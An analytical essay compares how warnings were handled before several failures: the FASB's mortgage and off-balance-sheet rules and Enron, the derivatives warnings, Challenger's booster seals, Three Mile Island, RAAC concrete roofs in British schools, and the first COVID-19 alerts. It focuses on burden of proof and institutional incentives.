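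The 22% is the best result from many versions of the strategy. In a summary of an earlier draft, Steve LeCompte, in *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, gives a range of 0.18% to 0.55% a month for 1995 to 2014, or roughly 2% to 7% a year. That is still a lot for information anyone could read free of charge. Length may be part of the explanation, since annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to the NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*

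This method can only detect what companies write. If most lenders did not change their disclosures after December 2005, as Smith testified, even a careful reader would have learned little from them.

### When the debt went on the balance sheet

The FASB had taken a stronger line in December 1990, when it approved Statement 106. Most companies that had promised health care to their retired staff recorded only the bills they paid each year. The new rule required them to record the promise itself as a liability, as the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) explains. For a company that expects to pay $10 million a year for 25 years, that liability has a present value of about $107 million at 8% interest. The rule didn't change what companies would pay their retirees, but readers of their accounts could now see the debt.

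Many companies then cut retiree health benefits. EBRI (2005) attributes most of the changes to Statement 106, and reports that the share of private employers offering health cover to retirees under 65 fell from 22% in 1997 to 13% in 2002. That fall is weak evidence that the rule caused the cuts, because it came long after the rule and health costs were rising. *SFAS No. 106 and Benefit Reductions in Employer-Sponsored Retiree Health Care Plans* (Mittelstaedt et al., 1995) covers the years around the change and finds strong evidence that the rule's effect on reported figures was a cause of the cuts, even after controlling for industry, financial weakness and each company's own health costs.

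Other research casts doubt on this. In an article in CFO, the accounting researcher Julia D'Souza calls Statement 106 "simply the scapegoat" for cuts that companies already wanted. The rule let companies book the whole debt at once or spread it over many years. Of those that booked it at once, 14.2% later reduced benefits, compared with 7.1% of those that spread it. Companies with strong unions were more likely to book it all at once, perhaps because reporting an alarming debt helped managers negotiate cuts they had already decided to make.

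There is also little evidence that investors learned much from the move. *The value relevance of financial statement recognition vs. disclosure* (1999) studied companies that first estimated the debt in a note and later recognised it on the balance sheet. Share prices reflected the recognised figure more strongly than the earlier estimate, but the difference was modest and depended on the statistical model.

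Incentives alone could explain much of the difference between the responses to Statement 106 and the 2005 mortgage note. Statement 106 put a number on the balance sheet, but the cost it covered was also one that managers could cut at retirees' expense. A lender that took the 2005 note seriously would have had to give up profitable business.

### The 3% rule and Enron

Companies could keep debt off their balance sheets by putting it in a special purpose entity, a separate legal vehicle set up for a narrow job such as holding a pool of loans. At a U.S. House (2002) hearing, a committee member explained that the accounting rule of the time let a company leave such an entity off its own balance sheet if outside investors put up at least 3% of the entity's capital. In the example at the start of this section, outsiders need to invest only $1.5 million of the $50 million for the company to keep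 $48.5 million of debt off its balance sheet.

The energy company Enron got round even this 3% requirement. Joseph Mason, a finance professor, told the Senate Banking Committee that Enron lent outsiders the money for their 3% and guaranteed the rest, so it kept most of the risk. In late 2001 Enron restated its accounts and went bankrupt.

The FASB had been trying for years to write a better rule. *Enron Inspires Accounting Changes*, a press report from 2002, describes protests from companies and accounting firms at each step. The project had no deadline. After Enron's bankruptcy the FASB moved quickly, and its early discussions favoured raising the 3% threshold to as much as 10%. Ray Simpson, who managed the project, told CFO that 3% "doesn't seem to be doing the job".

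It is unclear whether finishing the project earlier would have stopped Enron. Accounting Today's *Jenkins to Congress* reports that Edmund Jenkins, the FASB's chairman at the time, gave lawmakers a long account of existing standards that he thought should have prevented the collapse. Lynn Turner (2002), a former chief accountant of the SEC, described clear breaches of the rules. In 1997, for example, Enron failed to make corrections proposed by its auditor that would have cut its reported profit of $105 million by $51 million.

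At a later U.S. House hearing, a committee member said one of Enron's entities had failed the 3% test only on a technicality, so the rule itself had allowed much of the arrangement. A tougher rule would probably have exposed more of Enron's debt, although a company that broke the old rules might have broken a tougher one too.

The FASB's replacement rule required the party that would bear most of an entity's expected losses to consolidate it. Companies found a way around this as well. Suppose an entity holds $1 billion in mortgages, and the bank's model gives a range of losses from zero to $10 million. An investor who agrees to take the first $6 million of losses then bears most of the expected loss, so the bank can leave the entity off its balance sheet. If the bank has guaranteed the rest and losses reach $200 million, it pays $194 million.

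The FASB also exempted "qualifying" entities, which were supposed to only collect payments and pass them on. Lenders put subprime mortgages into these, although somebody would have to renegotiate any that went bad. Herz had once told the board about a nightmare of a 70-storey building full of people managing a supposedly passive entity.

According to Young's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, the board knew about this problem when he arrived in 2005. It proposed changes that year but held at most two meetings on the subject during the two years when subprime lending grew fastest. When Young asked why, the staff told him that accurate accounting would undermine deals worth many billions of dollars. He described constant lobbying by companies and their regulators, and resistance from the Federal Reserve. He believed the FASB could act only when a crisis gave it political cover. Young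 was not a neutral witness, since he wanted more investors on the board, but the timing of the changes after Enron and again in 2008 fits his account.

The industry's objections had some merit. George Miller of the American Securitization Forum, a trade association, told the same hearing that adding a whole entity to a company's balance sheet can mislead readers as badly as leaving it out, because outside investors bear some of the losses. He and Young favoured showing the entity's debts as a deduction from its assets. Young also cited research showing that investors generally distrusted the existing accounting treatment and reversed it in their own calculations.

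### Two official warnings about derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. In May 1994 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), published a report on them. Its testimony that month, GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), explained that 15 large dealers with extensive links to one another handled much of the US business, and that the sudden failure of one could cause liquidity problems, meaning a shortage of ready cash and willing buyers. The GAO wanted federal oversight of dealers owned by securities firms and insurance companies, which had largely escaped it, and better accounting rules. It could only recommend this. (The GAO tracks what happens to its recommendations, and that record is much better evidence than any single report.)

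Four years later, Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, wanted to examine part of the subject. Her focus was over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes documents from an April 1998 meeting at which other officials pressed her about the plan. On 7 May she went ahead with a concept release, which asks the public broad questions before an agency proposes any rules. The Federal Register published it as the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998).

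The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said they had "grave concerns". They questioned whether the CFTC had authority over these contracts and said Congress and all the regulators should settle the matter jointly (Treasury Department, 1998). They also feared legal uncertainty. The SEC explained in testimony that the CFTC could regulate swaps, the most common of these contracts, only if they counted as futures or commodity options. US law generally banned trading futures off an exchange, so if swaps were futures, a company losing money on one might ask a court to cancel it.

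That worry was reasonable, and Congress could have addressed it by declaring existing contracts valid. The Treasury's draft law would have gone further. Born told senators in July that it would stop the CFTC from taking action in the market (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, a heavy user of derivatives, nearly collapsed. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, a senator recalled that he and a House colleague had responded by asking a working group of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, SEC and CFTC for recommendations. The group reported unanimous findings, but Born had left the CFTC by then. Despite her warning and the near collapse that followed it, Congress passed a law in December 2000 that kept most over-the-counter derivatives outside the CFTC's authority.

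### The seven questions

| Question | 2005 mortgage note | Off-balance-sheet project | Derivatives warnings | Statement 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, lenders and investors | Yes, the FASB's own board | Yes, Congress; the CFTC's own power was in dispute | Yes, company managers |
| Did it name an action and a date? | Disclosure, if the company thought it necessary | An action, but no deadline | GAO named actions; the CFTC asked questions | Yes, both |
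| Who would bear the cost of acting? | Lenders | Companies with hidden debts | Dealers | Companies at first, then retirees |
| Who had to prove their case? | People who saw a danger | People who wanted a new rule | People who wanted regulation | Neither side: companies had to report the debt anyway |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | No | No | No | Yes, in every annual report |
| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | Yes, to the SEC | Investors could go to the SEC | Born went to Congress and lost | No need |
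| Had earlier alarms proved false? | The loans had performed well so far | Warnings since 1987, but few failures before Enron | No large dealer had failed since 1994 | No forecast involved |

Statement 106 differs from the other cases in two ways. Managers had to respond every year, whatever they thought of the danger, and acting saved them money. In the other cases, the people warned could say nothing and keep making money. The table can't separate the effects of these two differences. A fair test would need a rule that forced companies to recognise a debt when reducing it would lower their profits.

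Having a higher authority to appeal to was of limited use. The SEC, which oversaw the FASB, asked it in January 2008 to improve the rules on off-balance-sheet entities, but Young testified that the SEC had also allowed the managers of supposedly passive entities to do more. Born's appeal to Congress failed because the Treasury, Federal Reserve and SEC jointly opposed her there.

The record of earlier alarms probably hurt the 2005 note most. Bair explained that rising house prices had let struggling borrowers refinance or sell before they defaulted, which hid the weakness of the loans. Lenders could therefore point to several years of good results. But the FASB's staff had written that teaser rates might delay defaults, so good results were to be expected early on, whether or not the loans were sound.

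Off-balance-sheet accounting had a similar history. Mason told the Senate Banking Committee that the rating agency Moody's had written in 1987 that accounting rules did not fully capture the risks a company kept when it sold its loans. People who ignored that warning mostly did well for the next twenty years.

### How much did they foresee?

CFO opened its 2008 article by suggesting that the subprime crisis might not have happened if the financial world had paid more attention to the FASB's note. The staff correctly described the mechanism of default two years early. But they didn't forecast the fall in house prices that turned missed payments into enormous losses, and they gave no probability or date. They were writing about what lenders should tell investors, so they had no reason to ask what would happen if banks could no longer borrow from one another.

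Herz pointed out that many buyers of mortgage securities also relied on high ratings. An investor could have believed the whole note and still bought a top-rated security, expecting others to take the first losses. A senator twice asked Smith whether tougher rules on off-balance-sheet entities would have reduced the crisis, and both times he said he didn't know.

The GAO came closer to describing how the 2008 crisis would spread. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue that September because it had sold vast numbers of credit default swaps, derivatives that pay out when a borrower defaults. AIG was a large dealer with links to many others, and it belonged to one of the groups the GAO had wanted under federal oversight. But credit default swaps barely existed in 1994, and the GAO could not have known that mortgages would be the weak point.

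Fourteen years also passed between that warning and the crisis. If the chance of a major dealer failing were 5% a year, there would be a 49% chance of fourteen years without a failure (0.95¹⁴), so neither the long gap nor the single crisis shows whether the GAO judged the risk correctly. Born's concept release is even harder to evaluate as a forecast because it consisted mainly of questions.

The boldest prediction came from Consumers Union, the campaign group that published the magazine Consumer Reports. In its *Letter to various agencies commending the Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risk*, the group welcomed the bank regulators' 2006 guidance but said it left out millions of high-risk loans, and warned of a foreclosure crisis that could displace more people than Hurricane Katrina had. The regulators could not have known whether that forecast was right, but they could have counted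 the loans their guidance didn't cover.

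## Engineering memos and safety alerts: Challenger, Three Mile Island and crumbling concrete

The FASB's staff had to warn lenders who did not work for them and could ignore them. Engineers' warnings can fail to prevent an accident even when the engineers work for the organisation that runs the risk, or for its supplier, as they often do. Months before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, engineers described the dangers in memos to their own managers.

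### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters came in steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"). Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

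The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the fault to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure. Thiokol had expected it to close. The head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch sent memos to his superior in January 1978 and January 1979 objecting to the design. The Commission found no reply to either.

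On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of one primary O-ring. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings. A year later Marshall stopped treating the back-up ring as dependable, because it could lose contact as the joint opened. Many managers still believed it would work in all but rare cases.

Engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still made a seal, so they accepted the damage with a margin of about 5%. In June 1985, Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the back-up ring was damaged too. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but this one never did.

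On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. He asked for a team dedicated to the problem and warned that without one the company risked losing a flight.

Boisjoly's memo reached the right person, and three weeks later Lund announced a task force, which was roughly what Boisjoly had asked for. But he had not asked anyone to stop flying. The day before the announcement, Thiokol and Marshall managers had told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical matter and that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on them.

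The task force had only eight to ten committed engineers and struggled to get help from the rest of the company. One of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report in October with the word "HELP!" He came to believe Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told his colleagues on the task force. When asked later whether he had raised this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

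In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force had not solved it. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, called that entry an error, but because of it the final reviews did not list the seals as an open problem.

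### Proving that it would fail

By then Thiokol had evidence that cold made the rings seal less reliably. In early 1985 its engineers had squeezed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The back-up ring could be relied on to seal only in about the first sixth of a second after ignition. The test was harsher than a real launch in one respect, because it left out the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place.

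On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. According to testimony gathered by the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a telephone conference that evening with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, and Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

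Mulloy disputed their reading of the data. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol told NASA it recommended launch.

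In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. That night, Boisjoly testified, the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund noticed the reversal only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Whoever carries the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is before an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved the joints would fail, because five of them did not. The engineers believed that the cold put the joint in conditions they did not understand. That would have been enough to stop the launch in an ordinary review, but it could not meet the standard they faced that night.

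Marshall's managers had reasons for their position, however. Hardy testified that the discussion was much like others he had heard about flight readiness. The 53°F limit was new, and Mulloy objected to setting a launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol had fired a test motor on the ground at 40°F without damaging its field joints. O-rings had also sealed at 30°F in two tests with pressurised gas, although not in a real joint.

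Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F. But as he understood it, Thiokol had tested the motor for use only down to 40°F, and he did not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to launch below that. A compromise limit of 40°F would have met most of Mulloy's objections and still stopped the launch.

### The flights left off the chart

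During the call someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also let soot past a primary ring, and argued that temperature therefore could not be the explanation. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight had been blacker and had covered more of the joint. He said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked to.

Seven earlier flights had come back with field-joint damage, at ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. That list shows no obvious pattern. The Commission found that the managers had compared only these flights and had left out the ones that came back undamaged. Adding them changes the picture:

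| Ring temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

(The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 0.4%. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights comes from the data. A change in leak testing might also explain the damage. In February 1984 technicians began testing the field joints at a higher pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through to the rings, and all four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights after the change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warm ones.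 The chance of that by luck is still only about 1%.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) analysed the 23 flights more fully. The University of Waterloo uses their article to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joint. (Columbia Magazine gives 36°F, the air temperature.) Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk to about 2%. By the rule for acting on a warning, waiting was worthwhile unless the delay would have done more than about a ninth as much harm as losing a shuttle and seven lives.

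The 13% estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Even at that risk, Challenger was likely to survive the launch, and if it had, people might have remembered the engineers' objection as a false alarm. A 2% risk on a mild day is also far too high for a vehicle meant to fly many times a year. At that rate there was a 62% chance of 24 safe launches in a row, so managers could learn little about whether the joint was sound from the shuttle's record before Challenger.

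The engineers may not have had the data for a chart that could have saved the crew. Boisjoly later said they had tried to get the launch temperatures for all the flights and did not have them. NASA and Thiokol should have done the analysis in the months before the launch, when there was time to collect the figures, but neither did.

### Misconduct or mistake?

The Commission blamed managers as well as the seal. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. After the damage found in June 1985, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it for six consecutive flights. His superiors in Houston and Washington did not know about the constraint.

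Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case, began by assuming that the managers had broken rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how the archives changed her mind. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before each flight, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman, was standard wording for other shuttle parts too. Even "catastrophe", the word Boisjoly used in July 1985, was an official category covering more than 700 parts, so managers could read his memo as routine. She concluded that the accident came from mistake and conformity, not misconduct.

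Vaughan's evidence about the earlier years is strong. The engineers who opposed the launch had helped write the analyses that justified previous flights, and Boisjoly himself told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. She also found a form of hindsight bias in the inquiry. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify.

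She overstates some points. She complains that the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray, saying he had called the booster design unacceptable when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes Ray's phrase correctly. Boisjoly's memo also contained the words "honest and very real fear", which belong to no official category. When Boisjoly read her draft, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets."

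The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers broke the rules, NASA needed different managers or stricter enforcement. If they followed the rules, NASA needed different rules, because replacements would probably have made the same decision. The events after the teleconference support Vaughan on this, but they do not excuse the people involved.

Earlier that evening, Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had suggested that his boss, Stanley Reinartz, alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz decided not to. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the seals. Mulloy told the Commission that the question belonged at his level, and that Thiokol's new recommendation had resolved it.

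The warning therefore stopped in two places. In Utah, Thiokol's managers replaced the objection with an approval, and in Florida, Marshall's managers treated that approval as settling the matter. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, testified that they had not known of the objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known, which is easy to say afterwards, but nobody gave him the chance to decide.

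### Three Mile Island: the questions nobody answered

At Three Mile Island, the warning was never even debated. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that an engineer had written down both the mistake and its remedy 13 months before the accident.

The reactor's design made the mistake easy. Water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. If the valve sticks open, water escapes and the pressure drops, which makes the remaining water boil. The steam bubbles push water up into the pressuriser, so its gauge rises while the reactor is losing water. Operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of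 the pressure. An operator who followed that training would see the gauge rise and turn off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

This happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at only 9% power, the operators found the stuck valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was not damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both plants. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, one of its engineers, wrote to several colleagues proposing that the company tell its customers when to leave the pumps running. An engineer in the department that dealt with customers replied that the Ohio operators had followed their training, and raised the problem of filling the system with water.

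Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the argument in February 1978. He wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed instructing operators to leave the pumps on until pressure and temperature readings showed the water was safely below boiling point. He revised the wording a week later, after colleagues commented.

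The instruction still did not go out. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, a manager in the customer department, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, who managed another engineering group, to ask whether Dunn's rule might fill the system completely and what that might do to the equipment. The questions were sensible, since a bad instruction could itself have caused an accident. They went unanswered until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

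On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the plant's second reactor, which was running at close to full power. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but within about five minutes the operators had cut back the flow because the pressuriser reading was high. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and later examination showed that about half the core had melted. Little radiation escaped. Kemeny's commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running.

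Dunn's rule might have worked even in a control room full of alarms. The case for this is stronger than in most disasters, because the rule covered the action that ruined the core and specified which readings operators should trust instead of the misleading gauge. The commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and that the company had not told its customers. After the accident, the industry created new reporting bodies, partly so that plants would learn of such failures.

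Other people had seen parts of the problem. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity supplier, had worked out that the pressuriser gauge could mislead operators during a small leak. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, spent months pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse and finally met two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

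Dunn's warning was understood but not acted on, though nobody at the company had refused his proposal or decided that the danger was small. The customer department was waiting for an engineering answer, Karrasch's group had other work, and the old instructions stayed in force.

### Concrete roofs in British schools

The third warning, about reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC), came from outside the organisation that had to act, and officials believed it fairly early. RAAC is light because it is full of air bubbles. British builders used RAAC planks, mostly in flat roofs, from the 1950s to the 1990s. The material is much weaker than ordinary concrete and grips its steel reinforcement poorly, so a plank depends heavily on short cross-wires near its ends, where it rests on the wall. If the wires are missing or the plank barely overlaps the wall, the end can shear off suddenly, and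 an inspector in the classroom below may see nothing wrong beforehand.

The Building Research Establishment, then a government agency, described cracked and sagging concrete planks in 1996. In July 2018 part of the roof of a primary school in Kent collapsed at a weekend, when the building was empty. That December the Department for Education and the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the owners of school buildings about the collapse.

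The Standing Committee on Structural Safety, a small group of experts supported by the engineering institutions, issued its alert in May 2019. It advised owners to find out whether they had RAAC and to consider replacing planks installed before 1980, which had outlived their expected service life. The committee could not inspect a school, close a room or pay for a roof, and no single recipient of the alert could do all three. In England the department provides most of the money for school buildings, but councils, academy trusts (charities that run state schools) and church bodies are responsible for maintaining them.

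The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Condition of school buildings* (June 2023) that the department had been considering the danger since late 2018 but did not know which schools contained RAAC. The department's national survey of school buildings relied on what surveyors could see, and paint or a suspended ceiling can hide RAAC planks.

In 2021 the department published guidance on identifying the material, and in March 2022 it sent a questionnaire to the responsible bodies. By May 2023 they had finished checking 6,300 of the 14,900 schools with buildings of the relevant age. They had identified 572 schools that might contain RAAC. Specialists had confirmed it in 65 of the schools they had visited, and 24 of those needed immediate action.

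Since the summer of 2021 the department's risk register had rated the collapse of a school building, causing death or injury, as very likely, so disbelief does not explain the delay. A shortage of money explains some of it. The department estimated in 2020 that schools needed £5.3 billion a year for maintenance and repairs. It asked the Treasury for an average of £4 billion and got £3.1 billion. But a questionnaire costs very little, so the shortage does not explain why the department took almost three years after the alert to send one out.

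Until summer 2023, the department's policy was to close a room only if a surveyor judged its planks to be in critical condition. Ministers then learned that planks rated lower risk had failed, including some in an English school. On 31 August, days before the start of term, the department told 104 schools, nurseries and colleges to close any area with RAAC unless they had made it safe. About 50 others had already taken precautions. The number of affected schools and colleges in England eventually passed 230.

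The new failures showed that surveyors could not reliably see which planks were dangerous, as the old policy had assumed, so the department reversed the burden of proof. From August a room stayed shut until somebody made it safe, whereas previously it had stayed open until somebody showed that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had wanted NASA to take the same approach to the Challenger launch in January 1986.

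A blanket closure in 2019 would have been harder to defend. The department had one collapse to go on, and it couldn't have closed rooms it hadn't found. Sending children home also harms them. But none of this justified a slow search. Finding the planks was worthwhile whether the danger was large or small, and every later decision depended on it. The warning stalled at this stage, when the search was in the hands of thousands of separate bodies with no deadline.

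### The seven questions

| Question | Challenger, eve of launch | Three Mile Island, Dunn's memo | School roofs, 2019 alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, managers at Thiokol and Marshall, but not the launch director | Yes, managers at the reactor's maker | Yes, the department and the owners, who each controlled part of the solution |
| Did it name an action and a date? | Yes, no launch below 53°F | An exact instruction, but no date | Inspection and possible replacement, but no date |
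| Who would bear the cost of acting? | NASA, and Thiokol if it annoyed its customer | The maker, but the cost was small | Schools, the department and the Treasury |
| Who had to prove their case? | The engineers who wanted to wait | The engineers who wanted a new instruction | People who thought a room unsafe, until August 2023 |
| Did the addressee owe an answer? | No | No | No, unlike the recipient of a coroner's letter |
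| Could the sender go over the addressee's head? | No formal route, and nobody tried an informal one | Possibly, to the regulator, but Dunn did not | The committee could publish but not compel |
| Had earlier alarms proved false? | 24 launches had returned safely despite damaged seals | Valves had stuck open before without serious harm | Most roofs had stood for decades |

Cost explains less here than it did in the accounting cases. Dunn's instruction would have taken Babcock & Wilcox some engineering time and postage, and the company had every reason to want its reactors to stay intact. His warning failed anyway, because no one person was responsible for answering questions about it. The shuttle engineers asked for a delay that would have embarrassed NASA and might have upset a customer, yet they got a hearing that lasted over two hours.

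Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue also causes delays. NASA had already delayed Challenger three times and the previous mission seven times, and if any engineer's doubt could stop a launch, a shuttle with hundreds of critical parts would seldom fly. In January 1986, it would have been enough to have a narrower rule requiring the people proposing a flight to show that equipment was safe before flying it outside tested conditions.

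The reactor engineers' problem needed a different rule because it concerned an instruction already in use at every plant of that design, rather than a new proposal. Hallman's questions would have taken some analysis to answer, but even a six-month deadline would have expired in February 1979, leaving several weeks to send out the new instruction before the accident.

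## Early pandemic alerts: one signal, different responses

Bert Dunn's memo about reactor pumps went to a few managers at one company, so we can't tell what another company would have done with it. An outbreak alert goes to the whole world at once, so we can compare how countries respond. In the first days of January 2020, health officials everywhere could read the same short reports about pneumonia in Wuhan, China. Taiwan acted on them within hours and South Korea within days, while the UK and the United States let most of February pass.

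### Who watches for outbreaks

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is a free service of the International Society for Infectious Diseases. Its specialist moderators collect local news, official notices and messages from doctors, and add their own comments. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a software platform, does similar work on a larger scale, searching news sites and other public material, including ProMED, for signs of unusual disease. The people who run these services can't close an airport or order a test.

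The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, helps lead that platform and has more standing, but not much more power. It works under the International Health Regulations, which legally bind almost every country. The version in force in 2020 dated from 2005, and governments had finished it quickly after SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2003. A government must assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must tell WHO within another 24 hours. An outbreak meets that test if it involves at least two of the following: serious effects on health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of spread abroad, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

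WHO's director-general can then consult a committee of outside experts and declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a group that reviewed the pandemic response for WHO's member states, calls this the loudest alarm the director-general can sound. The declaration comes with advice that governments are free to ignore. The Regulations also prohibit unnecessary interference with travel and trade, partly so that countries don't suffer for reporting an outbreak honestly.

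### From a translated news story to a pandemic

ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is timestamped 23:59 on 30 December, already 31 December in China. It was a request for information, made up mostly of two translated articles from a Chinese business news site. They described urgent notices from Wuhan's health commission and 27 cases of viral pneumonia, mostly among seafood market workers. Seven of the cases were critical. One article said that citizens "need not panic".

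The moderator, who had covered SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome, a related disease), found the social media activity "very reminiscent" of the rumours at the start of SARS. But they also asked whether anyone had ruled out Legionnaires' disease, and mentioned plague cases in Inner Mongolia. A reader could reasonably have taken the post as a reason to watch closely, but hardly as proof of a new pandemic.

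WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December. Its monitoring system picked up the ProMED post, its office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan, and Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask for more information. Detection therefore worked well once Wuhan's notices had leaked.

| Date | What anyone could know | What the four governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan reports 27 cases | Taiwan starts checking passengers on flights from Wuhan |
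| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments to 44 cases | South Korea is already screening arrivals from Wuhan |
| 11–13 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public; Thailand confirms a case | The US starts screening at three airports on 17 January |
| 20 January | China confirms spread between people | Taiwan opens its epidemic command centre; South Korea reports its first case |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan; WHO's experts are split over declaring an emergency | The UK's scientific advisers have just held their first meeting |
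| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China | The next day the US announces a ban on most foreign travellers from China |
| 4 February | China has 20,471 confirmed cases and 24 other countries have 176 | South Korea authorises a commercial test |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries | The US declares a national emergency on 13 March; the UK advises people to avoid contact on 16 March and locks down on 23 March |

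The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when WHO's expert committee first met, which would make the declaration about eight days late. It also thought WHO could have told governments to assume the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. WHO had mentioned the possibility and advised health workers to protect themselves, but it kept to its usual practice of reporting what the evidence supported. The Panel's proposal would have reversed the burden of proof, much as the Department for Education did for English school roofs in 2023.

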